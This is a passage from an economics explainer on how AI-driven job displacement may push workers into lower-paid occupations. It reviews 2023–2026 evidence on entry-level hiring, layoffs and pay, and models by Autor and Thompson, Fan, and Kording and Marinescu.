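Automation can also change who is able to do the lower-paid job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two clerical occupations that computers transformed. The table shows employment and inflation-adjusted average hourly pay in each.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
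| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks were the better paid of the two in 1980, so the two occupations swapped places on the ladder.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that automation left. Accounting software took over simple work, such as recording transactions, and left clerks to solve problems and find the causes of discrepancies. People who had been useful mainly for the simple work no longer qualified, and those who could do the rest became more valuable. Inventory systems took over the hardest parts of inventory clerks' work, such as calculating prices, and left counting, stocking and weighing. Many more people could do those tasks, and their entry into the job held pay down.

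Their model ranks tasks and workers by expertise on a scale from 0 to 1, with workers spread evenly along it. Workers can do any task at or below their own level, and to hold an occupation they must be able to do every task in it that machines have not taken over. If machines can do tasks up to 0.3, an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.5 is open to half of all workers. When machines reach 0.5, only its tasks that need no expertise remain, so anybody can do the job and its pay falls to the level of other jobs open to everyone. An occupation whose hardest task is at 0.8 is still open to only a fifth of workers. Machines now do more of its easier work, which makes those workers more productive and raises their pay.

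Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations, scoring each task by how rare and specialized the words in its official description were. Wages rose by about 18% when an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation. For a given number of tasks, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in the score was associated with a 5% fall in employment per decade relative to other occupations.

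The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on jobs. Autor and Thompson used the routine tasks that each occupation had in 1977 to predict how its expertise would change. The prediction matched later wages well, but it matched later employment only after they removed four occupations that had shrunk drastically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. Automation destroyed most of the jobs in these occupations, which is how a cascade begins, so the theory is a better guide to occupations that survive. Autor and Thompson also could not determine how much of the change in pay came from a change in who did the work. They accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because firms needed only so much bookkeeping. Whatever the reason, there were 510,000 fewer of these jobs by 2018, even though their pay had risen.

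AI could make a hotel receptionist's job require less skill or more. If it takes over difficult rebookings and conversations in foreign languages, receptionists are left to greet guests and hand out keys. The hotel then has little reason to prefer a former accountant to a school leaver, so crowding out weakens, but the job pays less because almost anyone can do it. If AI takes over routine check-ins instead, the remaining receptionists deal with disputes and complicated requests. There are fewer of these jobs, they pay better, and the accountant is more likely to get one.

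The effect can also differ within an occupation. In their essay, Autor and Thompson apply the theory to software engineers. Writing standard code is the easy part of a senior engineer's job, so AI that does it lets senior engineers spend more time on design and should raise their pay. For junior engineers, writing standard code is the part that takes expertise, so their pay should fall, while people who know what they want to build but have little technical training may enter the field. The prediction for senior engineers holds only as long as they, rather than AI, do the design work.

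### Leaving work, and minimum wages

Displaced people who stop working do not compete for lower-paid jobs. Many workers stopped working after the German mass layoffs, often by retiring early.

Early retirement moves the cost from low-paid workers to the displaced workers, their families and the pension system. It also reduces spending, since pensions are usually smaller than salaries. It is mostly an option for people close to retirement age, while a 35-year-old with a mortgage is much more likely to take a worse job.

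Other people wait for a job like the one they lost, living on savings, a partner's income or unemployment benefits, which last about six months in most American states. If those jobs come back, as they often do after a recession, waiting protects lower-paid workers completely. If AI has removed them permanently, waiting only delays the move down. It could even make the effect on pay sharper, because people who lost their jobs in the same month would run out of benefits in the same month.

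People at the bottom may also stop working, as many non-graduates did in Beaudry and colleagues' account of the 2000s. When they leave, fewer people compete for the remaining jobs and the wage falls less. This makes the cascade look weaker in wage data, even though the people who left have lost all their wages.

A minimum wage similarly changes who bears the loss. In the earlier case, 30,000 people join an occupation with a million workers, the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and pay falls by 6%. If pay starts at $17 an hour and there is no minimum wage, it drops to $15.98. Everybody finds work, but a full-time worker loses about $2,100 a year.

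With a minimum wage of $16.50 an hour, pay can fall by only about 3%. Each full-time worker loses about $1,040, roughly half as much as without the minimum, but employers hire only 14,700 more people, which leaves 15,300 without a job. If employers rank applicants by education, most of the 15,300 will be people who would ordinarily have done this work. They are a much smaller group than those in work, but each of them loses far more.

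A minimum wage matters most in the lowest-paid jobs, where pay can fall only a little before reaching it. A minimum wage well below current pay would have no effect.

### Could AI move people up instead?

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), Autor argues that AI could let people with some basic training make decisions that only highly trained professionals make now. For example, a nurse practitioner with a good diagnostic system could handle cases that currently need a doctor. Autor and Thompson add in their essay that this could bring specialist care to rural areas that struggle to attract doctors.

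Training workers to move into higher occupations would work against the cascade. If 5,000 care assistants trained as nurses and 5,000 nurses took over work from doctors, 5,000 fewer people would compete for care assistants' jobs. That would leave room for people arriving from elsewhere, and care homes might have to raise pay.

Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to resist nurses taking on more of doctors' work. The law already limits what many American nurse practitioners may do without a doctor, and better software does not change the law. The licences that might protect nurses' pay from competition from displaced office workers would then also stop nurses from moving up.

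In their theory, upgrading also lowers the pay of people already in the higher occupation. If diagnosis no longer needs a doctor, doctors earn less, and some may move into jobs that nurses want. Whether both groups can do well depends on how many more patients come when care is cheaper. If the price of a consultation falls by 20% and the number of consultations rises by 30%, total spending rises by 4%, so there is slightly more money to share among doctors, nurses and software companies. If consultations rise by only 10%, spending falls by 12%, and at least one of the three must receive less. Their formal model assumes the favourable case, in which demand for an occupation's output rises by a larger percentage than its price falls.

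The new jobs may also not last. In chess and Go, a person working with a computer could briefly beat either one playing alone, but then the computers improved and the person added nothing. Autor and Thompson think the same may be happening in customer service, although AI tools there have helped inexperienced staff learn faster. A nurse who spends two years training to diagnose patients with AI could lose that work if clinics later stopped needing a person to check the AI's answers.

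## What the AI evidence of 2023–2026 shows

ChatGPT brought generative AI into everyday office work after its release in November 2022, so researchers have about four years of employment data. They know a good deal about which jobs have become scarcer, less about where displaced workers go, and almost nothing about pay in the occupations they enter.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could do or speed up.

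Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose by about 4%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22–25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. This gap was 15% in July 2025.

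The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young people left their jobs less often than before, and the drop in departures was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those that AI hardly touches. But the 22–25 age group turns over completely every four years, so it shrinks quickly when firms hire fewer beginners, even if they lay off nobody. This resembles the missing vacancies of the insurance office more than the layoffs in Citrini's story. Among workers aged 35–49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, so experienced professionals were not losing their jobs in large numbers, at least at these firms.

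The number of missing jobs is still small. Young workers made up less than 10% of all employees in the records, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations. A 21% shortfall in young workers' jobs in those occupations equals about 12% of all young workers' jobs and less than 1.2% of all jobs at these firms.

Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to replace work. The AI company Anthropic publishes an index of what people ask its model Claude to do, which separates requests to complete a task from requests for help with one. Employment among 22–25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation higher an occupation scored on requests to complete tasks. This effect shrinks steadily with age. Employment among workers aged 41–49 rose by about 2.4% for each standard deviation higher an occupation scored on requests for help.

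Goldman Sachs found a similar age pattern in other countries. According to 凤凰网's *华尔街投行巨头揭露AI正悄悄吃掉这些岗位* (2026), a Chinese news article about the bank's August report, an additional 10% of exposure to AI lowered annual hiring growth by only about 0.1 percentage points across all workers in France, Canada and the United States. For entry-level workers, it lowered hiring growth by more than 0.2 points in the United States and more than 0.6 in Australia.

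Many occupations exposed to AI are not especially high on the occupational ladder. They include software developers, but also receptionists, bank tellers, and file and bookkeeping clerks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, employment declined overall, with only small differences by exposure. In occupations where fewer than 30% have one, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and shrank in the most exposed, and the gap was visible up to age 30.

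So the link between exposure and lost jobs is clearest in the middle of the ladder. That complicates the cascade, because AI could also reduce the number of front-desk jobs that a displaced accountant might take. The accountant and a school leaver would then compete for fewer posts.

### Other explanations for the gap

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, any of which might explain why fewer young people are hired into them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table shows how much less employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms that had used ADP since 2018.

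| Differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Gap for ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| How much work people do from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (may be zero) |

Interest rates do not seem to explain the gap, although they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The most rate-sensitive work, such as construction, has low exposure to AI, and controlling for rates hardly changes the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked.

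Over-hiring during the pandemic explains only the early part of the decline. From 2018–2019 to mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. Technology firms also explain little of the decline, since leaving them out makes the estimate only slightly smaller.

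Education is harder to rule out, because allowing for it halves the gap. Generative AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn in formal education, in which case allowing for education removes some of AI's own effect, and the better estimate of the gap is about 18 points. Or something else may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic, in which case the better estimate is about 9 points or less.

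The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, it was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll records over a comparable period. Payroll records are probably more accurate about who holds which job, but ADP's clients are larger than the average employer and have more exposed jobs. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the difference between the two sources arises mostly in education, health care and public administration, and partly from changes in how the survey weights its answers.

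They have also become more cautious about one of their results. An earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), led with a 16% decline, estimated by comparing workers within the same firm so that a firm's general troubles could not explain it. After they improved the coding of occupations, such estimates still pointed to a decline but depended more on the choice of method. The 2026 version therefore leads with the simple comparison, which they describe as a fact about employment, without claiming that AI caused it.

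Other researchers found less evidence that AI is displacing workers. Fortune (2026) reported in May that economists at the New York Fed had concluded that exposure to AI had little to do with falling job postings, and that postings for highly exposed work had begun to fall before ChatGPT. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, cites work from Yale, MIT and Goldman Sachs that found no marked displacement so far. Using online career profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and lost junior jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records and still found that AI exposure mattered.

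These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the studies that found little effect looked at all workers or all postings, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that the effect on all workers is small. The main dispute is over the size and cause of the gap for young workers. The number of beginners in exposed jobs at ADP's clients has fallen, and this is well documented, but AI could have caused most of the decline or only a little of it.

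### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Employers blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and late 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count cited by Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. That is about 60,000 a year, equal to about one in forty of the 2.5 million Americans displaced in an ordinary recent year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the total with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres.

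The count of job cuts attributed to AI depends on what employers choose to say. A firm that wants to impress investors may credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway, and a firm that fears bad publicity may not mention AI when it was the reason. The count also varies greatly from month to month. Employers cited AI in 120,136 job cuts announced in the first nine months of 2026, 21% of the total and more than any other reason, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. In October they cited AI for only about 1,200.

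Past technologies reduced employment mainly by increasing departures, whereas the payroll study of AI found fewer hires and no rise in departures. 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰* summarizes an October report by Goldman Sachs economists on 25 occupations that technology had hit hard, such as photo processors, proofreaders and file clerks. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of about 25% in five years. The annual rate at which people left or lost their jobs rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Hiring fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points.

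One possible reason is that AI is at an earlier stage. Only 23% of American workplaces use it in any of their regular work, and Goldman Sachs's economists found that automation has usually eliminated more jobs when the economy weakens. If so, larger layoffs are still to come. Another possibility is that AI affects beginners first, because firms can stop hiring juniors while keeping the senior staff who know how to check the AI's work.

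The difference affects competition for lower-rung work. Experienced people who lose their jobs and take this work have long employment records, and employers may rank them above other applicants. Young people who never get a first office job compete for the same work with only their degree as an advantage.

### What happens to people who lose exposed jobs

Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, used the government's surveys of displaced workers to study how people fared after losing AI-exposed jobs. Lichtenberg reports that the data cover more than 15,000 people displaced between 2016 and 2025. Compared with other displaced workers, those who had lost exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs.

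Mei compared them with other displaced workers, so a general shortage of jobs cannot explain the difference, but a shortage of office jobs alone could, whatever its cause. The survey took place in January 2026, when only people in the sample who had lost their jobs at the start of 2025 could have been out of work for a full year. The one-year figure therefore probably rests on a small group or on some extrapolation.

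Displaced workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, compared with three weeks longer for those under 35. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning, and fewer of them held a second job alongside the new one. So although AI has mostly spared experienced workers, those who do lose their jobs have more trouble than younger ones.

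Mei considers these effects comparable in size to those of earlier technologies, which pushed displaced people into more routine work. It is less clear whether AI is doing the same. The one-line summary of Lichtenberg's article suggests that displaced workers' new jobs are also exposed to AI, but it gives no figure. If they are, these workers have mostly stayed in office work, where they could lose their jobs again, rather than moving into kitchens or warehouses.

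The government's results cover everybody who was displaced, whatever the reason. The share of re-employed full-time workers who matched their old pay fell from about 62% in the 2024 survey to about 49% in the 2026 survey, but AI probably explains little of that fall. The earlier group lost their jobs in 2021–2023, when employers were short of staff and people who changed jobs could demand higher pay. The later group faced much slower hiring in most kinds of work. The number of long-serving workers displaced also rose by 746,000 between the two periods, and 215,000 of that increase came from manufacturing, where language models do little of the work.

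The 49% also leaves out some of the workers who lost the most. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1.9 million long-serving workers had lost full-time jobs and were working again, but only 1.6 million of them were full-time employees. The pay comparison excludes the other 300,000, who had gone into part-time work or self-employment.

In the survey, the share of people displaced from professional and related occupations who were unemployed also rose, to 20.4%. But among those displaced from the information industry, which includes software publishers and is among the most exposed to AI, the share who had found work rose to 76.8%. Neither result separates the effect of AI from other influences on those workers.

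### From one shrinking occupation to another

Displaced workers put more downward pressure on pay in an occupation that is losing jobs than in one that is adding them. In the wage equation for a single rung, suppose that newcomers add 1% to the available labour and that both elasticities are 0.5. Pay still rises by 1% if demand is growing by 2%, but falls by 3% if demand is shrinking by 2%.

In the conference paper *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues examined which of these two kinds of occupation people enter. They used 2018 to 2024 data from a US household survey that records whether people's current job differs from their main job the year before. They kept only occupations with high exposure to AI and grouped them as growing, stable or declining, according to the government's ten-year employment projections.

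About 10.1% of workers in both declining and stable occupations changed occupation each year, compared with 9.5% in growing ones. Workers differed more in where they went, and Song and colleagues report that the odds of moving from a declining occupation to another declining one were 5.2 times the odds of moving to a growing one.

This number comes from a model that adjusts for workers' characteristics and the size of each occupation, and that uses moves out of stable occupations as the baseline. The unadjusted shares in the same paper are much less dramatic, and most people who left a declining occupation for a different one got out of declining work. Of every 100 such people, 38 went to another occupation that the government expects to shrink, 34 to a stable one and 28 to a growing one.

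Song and colleagues estimated that 30% of moves from one declining occupation to another were upward, compared with 43% of moves from a declining occupation to a growing one. They counted a move as upward if median earnings were at least 5% higher in the new occupation, so the other 70% of moves between declining occupations include sideways moves as well as falls. The estimates cover white workers aged 35–56 whose highest qualification is a high-school diploma, so they are a better guide to displaced clerks than to displaced lawyers.

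The paper has other limits as evidence on AI. Five of its seven years came before 2023, and it counts everyone who changed occupation, most of whom had probably not lost a job. Its categories rest on projections, which may be wrong. It also measures pay by each occupation's median, so a bookkeeper who became a payroll clerk on a much lower salary would look the same as one who kept the old pay.

The link to AI is more plausible in call centres, where tools that can replace staff already exist. According to 凤凰网's summary of the August Goldman Sachs report, call-centre employment was 39% below its historical trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany. These figures depend on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued, and they do not show what work former staff found.

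### Are newcomers crowding others out?

If many young people who would once have started in exposed jobs were taking other work instead, payroll records should show it. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 in less exposed ones. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47. Even if every additional job in less exposed occupations had gone to someone who would otherwise have had an exposed one, those jobs would have offset only about two-thirds of the loss.

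There is little sign that unusual numbers of young people moved into less exposed occupations. In the three least exposed groups of occupations, employment grew by 5% to 16% depending on age, with no clear pattern from young to old. If beginners were being diverted into this work, employment should have grown fastest among the young. Some beginners may instead have stayed in education, stopped looking for work or remained unemployed. According to Wilkins, Goldman Sachs strategist Sarah Dong notes that early-career technology workers have a higher unemployment rate than the technology industry as a whole, though beginners usually have higher unemployment.

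But the payroll records are poorly suited to detecting crowding out in the lowest-paid work. Shops, hotels and restaurants make up a smaller share of ADP's sample than of the economy, and the main results cover only full-time employees. Those results therefore exclude graduates who work part-time in a café or drive for a taxi app.

Job openings suggest that demand for some lower-paid work has held up. According to the Miami Herald, Goldman Sachs counted roughly 300,000 more openings in health care, food preparation and maintenance than in 2019, and about 450,000 fewer in the office work most exposed to AI. If many displaced office workers were seeking kitchen jobs, openings there would tend to fall because employers would fill them faster. The rise is therefore evidence against crowding out, although health care includes nursing and other jobs that displaced office workers cannot enter without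 long training.

Fortune also reports a Goldman Sachs finding that the mismatch between workers and available jobs was lower in spring 2026 than before the pandemic. The mismatch should have grown if many people were looking for work in occupations that had stopped hiring. But it would shrink if displaced workers gave up on their old occupations and applied for whatever was available, which is how a cascade begins.

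One figure fits crowding out better. Only 55.3% of long-serving workers who had lost jobs in leisure and hospitality were working again in January 2026, a significant fall from the survey two years earlier. The rate for displaced workers from most other industries did not change significantly. If former office staff were taking restaurant and hotel jobs, people who used to work there would find it harder to return, but the same would be true if restaurants had fewer customers.

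The monthly figures for leisure and hospitality are inconclusive. In June 2026, unemployment was 4.2% and the industry lost jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). In August, the industry was among the leaders in job growth, while information and finance lost jobs, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026). A move from office work into services would produce totals like August's, but that is a single month, and the totals would look the same if the changes in the two groups of industries were unrelated.

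None of these figures shows who got the jobs. A direct test of crowding out would need to compare the applicants employers hired with those they rejected, as the résumé experiments did in ordinary times.

### Pay in exposed occupations

The clearest estimate of lower pay comes from Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management. They compared pay in 11 occupations that use AI heavily, including programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts, with pay in less exposed ones. According to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*, real wages after 2023 grew 6.7 percentage points less in the exposed occupations. Edlich and Slok put the loss at $28 billion a year for about 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each. They found no significant effect on employment.

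The rival explanation is that the comparison group did unusually well. The boom in data centres has raised pay for electricians and construction workers, whose jobs have little exposure to AI. Part of the 6.7 points may therefore reflect higher pay for electricians rather than lower pay for programmers. AI would still be the cause, but by increasing demand for one group of workers rather than reducing it for another.

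Differences are much smaller in the payroll records, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay trends varied little by exposure or age. Among employees who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the employment gap of about 20 points. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure, and for older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs.

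The payroll records cover hundreds of occupations, while Edlich and Slok picked out 11 at the extreme. The records also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some highly exposed work, so firms may have cut pay in ways the records miss. Employers are also slow to change basic salaries, so weaker demand may take several years to show up in them. Another possibility is that the effects cancel out. In Autor and Thompson's account, automation raises pay in jobs that lose their easy tasks and lowers it in jobs that lose their hard ones.

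Edlich and Slok also found that wage growth slowed more for low earners than for high earners. That could be an early sign of a cascade, since people who lose better office jobs are likely to move into customer service. But customer service is also exposed to AI, so chatbots could equally have slowed wage growth directly by reducing demand for its staff. Both studies measure pay in the occupations that AI affects, and neither separates workers whose tasks AI took over from those who face more competition from other workers.

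### Pay where displaced workers arrive

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured the wages of people already working in the occupations that workers displaced by AI have entered.

The closest evidence is indirect, and it counts slightly against a cascade. In the payroll records, among employees who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew faster in jobs less exposed to AI. Less exposed occupations also did better in Edlich and Slok's data. If many displaced office workers had moved into that work, its pay should have fallen behind, or at least grown more slowly. But these are averages over a wide range of jobs, so faster pay growth for electricians could easily hide slower growth for hotel receptionists or delivery drivers. Axios also notes that real wage growth in the whole economy has fallen to zero.

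Two kinds of data each provide half of what a direct test needs. The government's survey records the job a displaced person lost and the one they found, but it covers only 15,000 people over ten years, spread across hundreds of occupations, so only a handful moved into any one occupation in any one state. Payroll records track the pay of millions of people month by month, but they don't cover workers who move to an employer outside the sample, and they include few shops and restaurants.

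Tax or social security records that include occupations, like those researchers have used in Denmark, could show both where displaced office workers went and what happened to pay in the jobs they took. A researcher could find towns where many former office workers had taken front-desk jobs, and compare them with similar towns where few had. The researcher would then track the pay of receptionists who had held their jobs since before the newcomers arrived, because the average for all receptionists would rise if employers paid the former office workers more. The same records could show whether young people without degrees had become less likely to get a first job at a front desk, a loss that would not appear in anyone's wages.

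## How to put the cascade into a forecast

Nobody has yet measured pay in the occupations that people displaced by AI enter, so forecasters have to calculate it. Many skip this step. They rate each occupation's exposure to AI, add up the workers in the most exposed ones, and report the total as the number at risk.

### Counting exposed jobs misplaces the losses

Suppose AI takes over half the work of a town's 200 bookkeepers. An exposure count records 100 jobs at risk, all of them in bookkeeping. If 30 of the displaced bookkeepers soon find equally good work, the count overstates the harm to bookkeepers. If another 40 take jobs at front desks and in shops, the count also leaves out the 40 people who would otherwise have had those jobs, and any raises that other workers there miss as a result.

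del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2019), in *Automation and occupational mobility*, built a simulation that includes these people. It links 464 American occupations according to how often workers moved between them from 2010 to 2017. In each step of just under seven weeks, firms lay off some workers and advertise vacancies. Each unemployed person applies for one job, most often in their old occupation or one that its workers commonly enter, and each firm with applicants picks one at random. Automation then moves jobs from occupations that computers can do to those they cannot, mostly within about ten years. The total number of jobs stays the same because everyone works shorter hours.

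The table shows how long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks) changed in five occupations. The automation probabilities come from a study by Frey and Osborne, which predates ChatGPT.

| Occupation | Probability of automation | Long-term unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | 0.72 | Rises by 19% |
| Pharmacy aides | 0.72 | Falls by about 19% |
| Statistical technicians | Above 0.6 | Falls |
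| Childcare workers | Below 0.1 | Rises |
| Electricians | Below 0.1 | Rises |

Statistical technicians lose jobs but can easily move to occupations that are growing. Childcare work grows in the simulation, but the number of applicants grows faster because so many people from other occupations can do the work. An exposure count would wrongly rank statistical technicians as worse off than childcare workers.

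Barriers between occupations also raise economy-wide unemployment. It rises from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7% with these barriers, compared with 4.1% to 4.7% if everyone could do any job.

The simulation leaves out wages, so extra applicants can only lengthen other people's job searches. It also bases its links between occupations on everyone who changed occupation. Robinson found that such people move about as far as laid-off workers do but slightly upwards in skill, so the simulation probably sends too few people into lower-skilled occupations. Its simulated employers pick applicants at random, so a laid-off analyst has no advantage over others applying for a childcare job.

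### Losses that spread sideways first

Fan's wage model in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) describes each of 306 occupations by how much it relies on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, using a US government database. An economist's work is 79% cognitive, 7% manual and 14% interpersonal, and a practical nurse's is 52%, 26% and 22%. The more similar two occupations' skill mixes are, the more readily workers switch between them when relative pay changes.

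To estimate how readily workers switch occupations, Fan looked at how employment shifted between 1980 and 2000 as automation lowered pay in some occupations. If all switches were equally easy, a 1% rise in an occupation's relative pay would attract about 3.1% more workers. With skills included in the model, the figure is 4.8% between cognitive occupations, 2.1% between manual ones, and 1.1% between occupations that use different skills.

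Fan then asked ChatGPT which of 19,200 work tasks generative AI could do on its own. It chose about a third of them, including 86% of an economist's tasks but only 8% of a practical nurse's. Most of the exposed occupations require similar skills. A data analyst could most easily become a financial analyst or a market researcher, but AI threatens those jobs too.

Fan illustrates the problem with four equally large occupations, two cognitive and two manual. The version below uses Fan's estimates, with analysts, accountants, cleaners and drivers as the four occupations. Whenever technology reduces demand for an occupation, the reduction is large enough that its pay would fall by 10% if nobody could change jobs. The table shows how much pay falls when people can change jobs, before counting any gain from cheaper production.

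| Occupations that lose demand | Analysts | Accountants | Cleaners | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | −5.0% | −2.8% | −1.1% | −1.1% |
| Analysts and accountants | −7.7% | −7.7% | −2.3% | −2.3% |
| All four | −10% | −10% | −10% | −10% |

In the first row, analysts avoid half their loss by moving into other jobs, mostly at the expense of accountants. Accountants lose more than twice as much as cleaners or drivers, although the technology directly affects none of these three jobs. In the second row, analysts lose more because they can no longer move into accountancy. Cleaners and drivers lose 2.3% through the cascade, less than a third of what the office workers lose.

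Workers can move to jobs that need similar skills and still earn less. An analyst who becomes a bookkeeping clerk does similar work for less money, and bookkeeping clerks are also highly exposed to AI. On this model, a forecaster should look for the first losses outside the automated occupations among clerks and receptionists, and only later among cleaners and care workers.

In the full model, 20–50% of a change in demand for an occupation passes through to its relative pay, and workers absorb the rest by moving between occupations. If all switches were equally easy, the figure would be 30% for every occupation. The most affected workers, whose occupation's pay drops by about a third, recover only around 20% of the loss by moving when the cause is past automation, and 27% when it is AI, because cognitive skills transfer more easily.

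In Fan's model, the occupations that AI affects least keep the most of their gains, at 40–45% of the rise in relative demand, because few displaced office workers have the skills to move into them and compete the gains away. This counts against a strong cascade, although Fan estimates pay relative to other occupations, not whether anyone's pay rises or falls overall.

The estimates for AI also depend on two assumptions. Fan assumes that a given amount of exposure to AI lowers pay as much as the same exposure to earlier automation did. Fan also assumes that people choose their occupation and always have a job, which rules out layoffs. Layoffs push more people into lower occupations than gradual decline does, so the model may underestimate how many people move down and how quickly.

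#### If AI matches past automation by 2030

Automation spread gradually from the mid-1980s, and workers moving between occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the change in demand. Fan also simulates a much faster change, in which AI reaches the same scale by 2030. In that simulation, moves absorb less than a third of the change at first and another third over the following decades. Pay in exposed occupations drops sharply until 2030 and then slowly recovers.

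People are slow to move because changing occupation is hard. In yearly data for 15 groups of occupations, Fan estimates that a 10% rise in one group's relative pay increases moves into it by less than 1%. This protects workers in lower-paid occupations from competition with office workers who can choose when to leave. But it also means that cleaners whose pay is falling can't quickly move to better work, so when laid-off workers do arrive, pay has to fall further to absorb them.

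### Crowding into physical work

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, assume that workers move freely between sectors. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which they must do in person. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take years of education. Initially, 30% of workers do physical work. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers from the intelligence sector crowd into physical work.

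Automation raises pay by increasing output, because physical workers are worth more when plans, designs and diagnoses are cheap. It lowers pay by crowding more people into the physical sector with the same buildings and machines. In the main version of the model, the percentage change in the wage is roughly

1.67 × (% rise in output − % rise in the physical sector's share of workers)

If automation raises output by 2% and the physical share from 30% to 31.5% (a 5% increase), pay falls by 5%. If output rises by 6% instead, pay rises by 1.7%.

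In the baseline simulation, pay first rises and then falls as automation advances. In Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, Marinescu warns that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks. A forecaster who sees office workers moving into physical jobs while pay is rising could therefore wrongly conclude that the cascade is harmless.

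The fall is not a firm prediction, though. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's parameters to illustrate a rise and fall. When they give physical work a larger weight in the economy, pay rises throughout. Pay also never falls in their main scenarios with growing AI capacity, whether capacity doubles every six months or every 24. Pay does fall and then recover when capacity doubles every 24 months and AI's output can replace physical goods and services fairly easily, as a video call can replace a visit.

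Kording and Marinescu's model has only one wage, which everyone earns, so it cannot show a former manager earning more than a cleaner or the two competing for a job. It also leaves out the cost of changing occupation, which accounts for much of the slow adjustment in Fan's model. Their result is therefore closer to where pay might settle than to what happens in the first few years.

The model provides a useful check because, under its assumptions, automation can lower pay only if the share of people doing physical work rises. Kording and Marinescu cite a study by Hampole and colleagues whose estimates imply that food preparation and serving have been losing employment share, because firms that don't use AI have grown more slowly. If that is typical of physical work, workers have not yet begun crowding into it.

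### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people for their forecasts instead of building a model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The participants forecast how they expected the American economy to develop, and how it would develop if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid case, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks.

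Economists gave the rapid case a 14% chance on average. The survey closed at the end of February 2026, so this figure doesn't reflect later advances in AI.

The survey asked what share of the labour force would work in each broad type of occupation. The table turns the economists' median answers for 2050 into numbers of people, using the adult population of 270 million that Karger and colleagues use in their calculations.

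| 2050 | As economists expect | With rapid AI progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force | 157 million | 149 million | −9 million |
| White-collar workers | 35 million (22%) | 30 million (20%) | −5 million |
| Blue-collar workers | 17 million (11%) | 12 million (8%) | −5 million |
| Care and service workers | 83 million (52.5%) | 85 million (57.1%) | +2 million |

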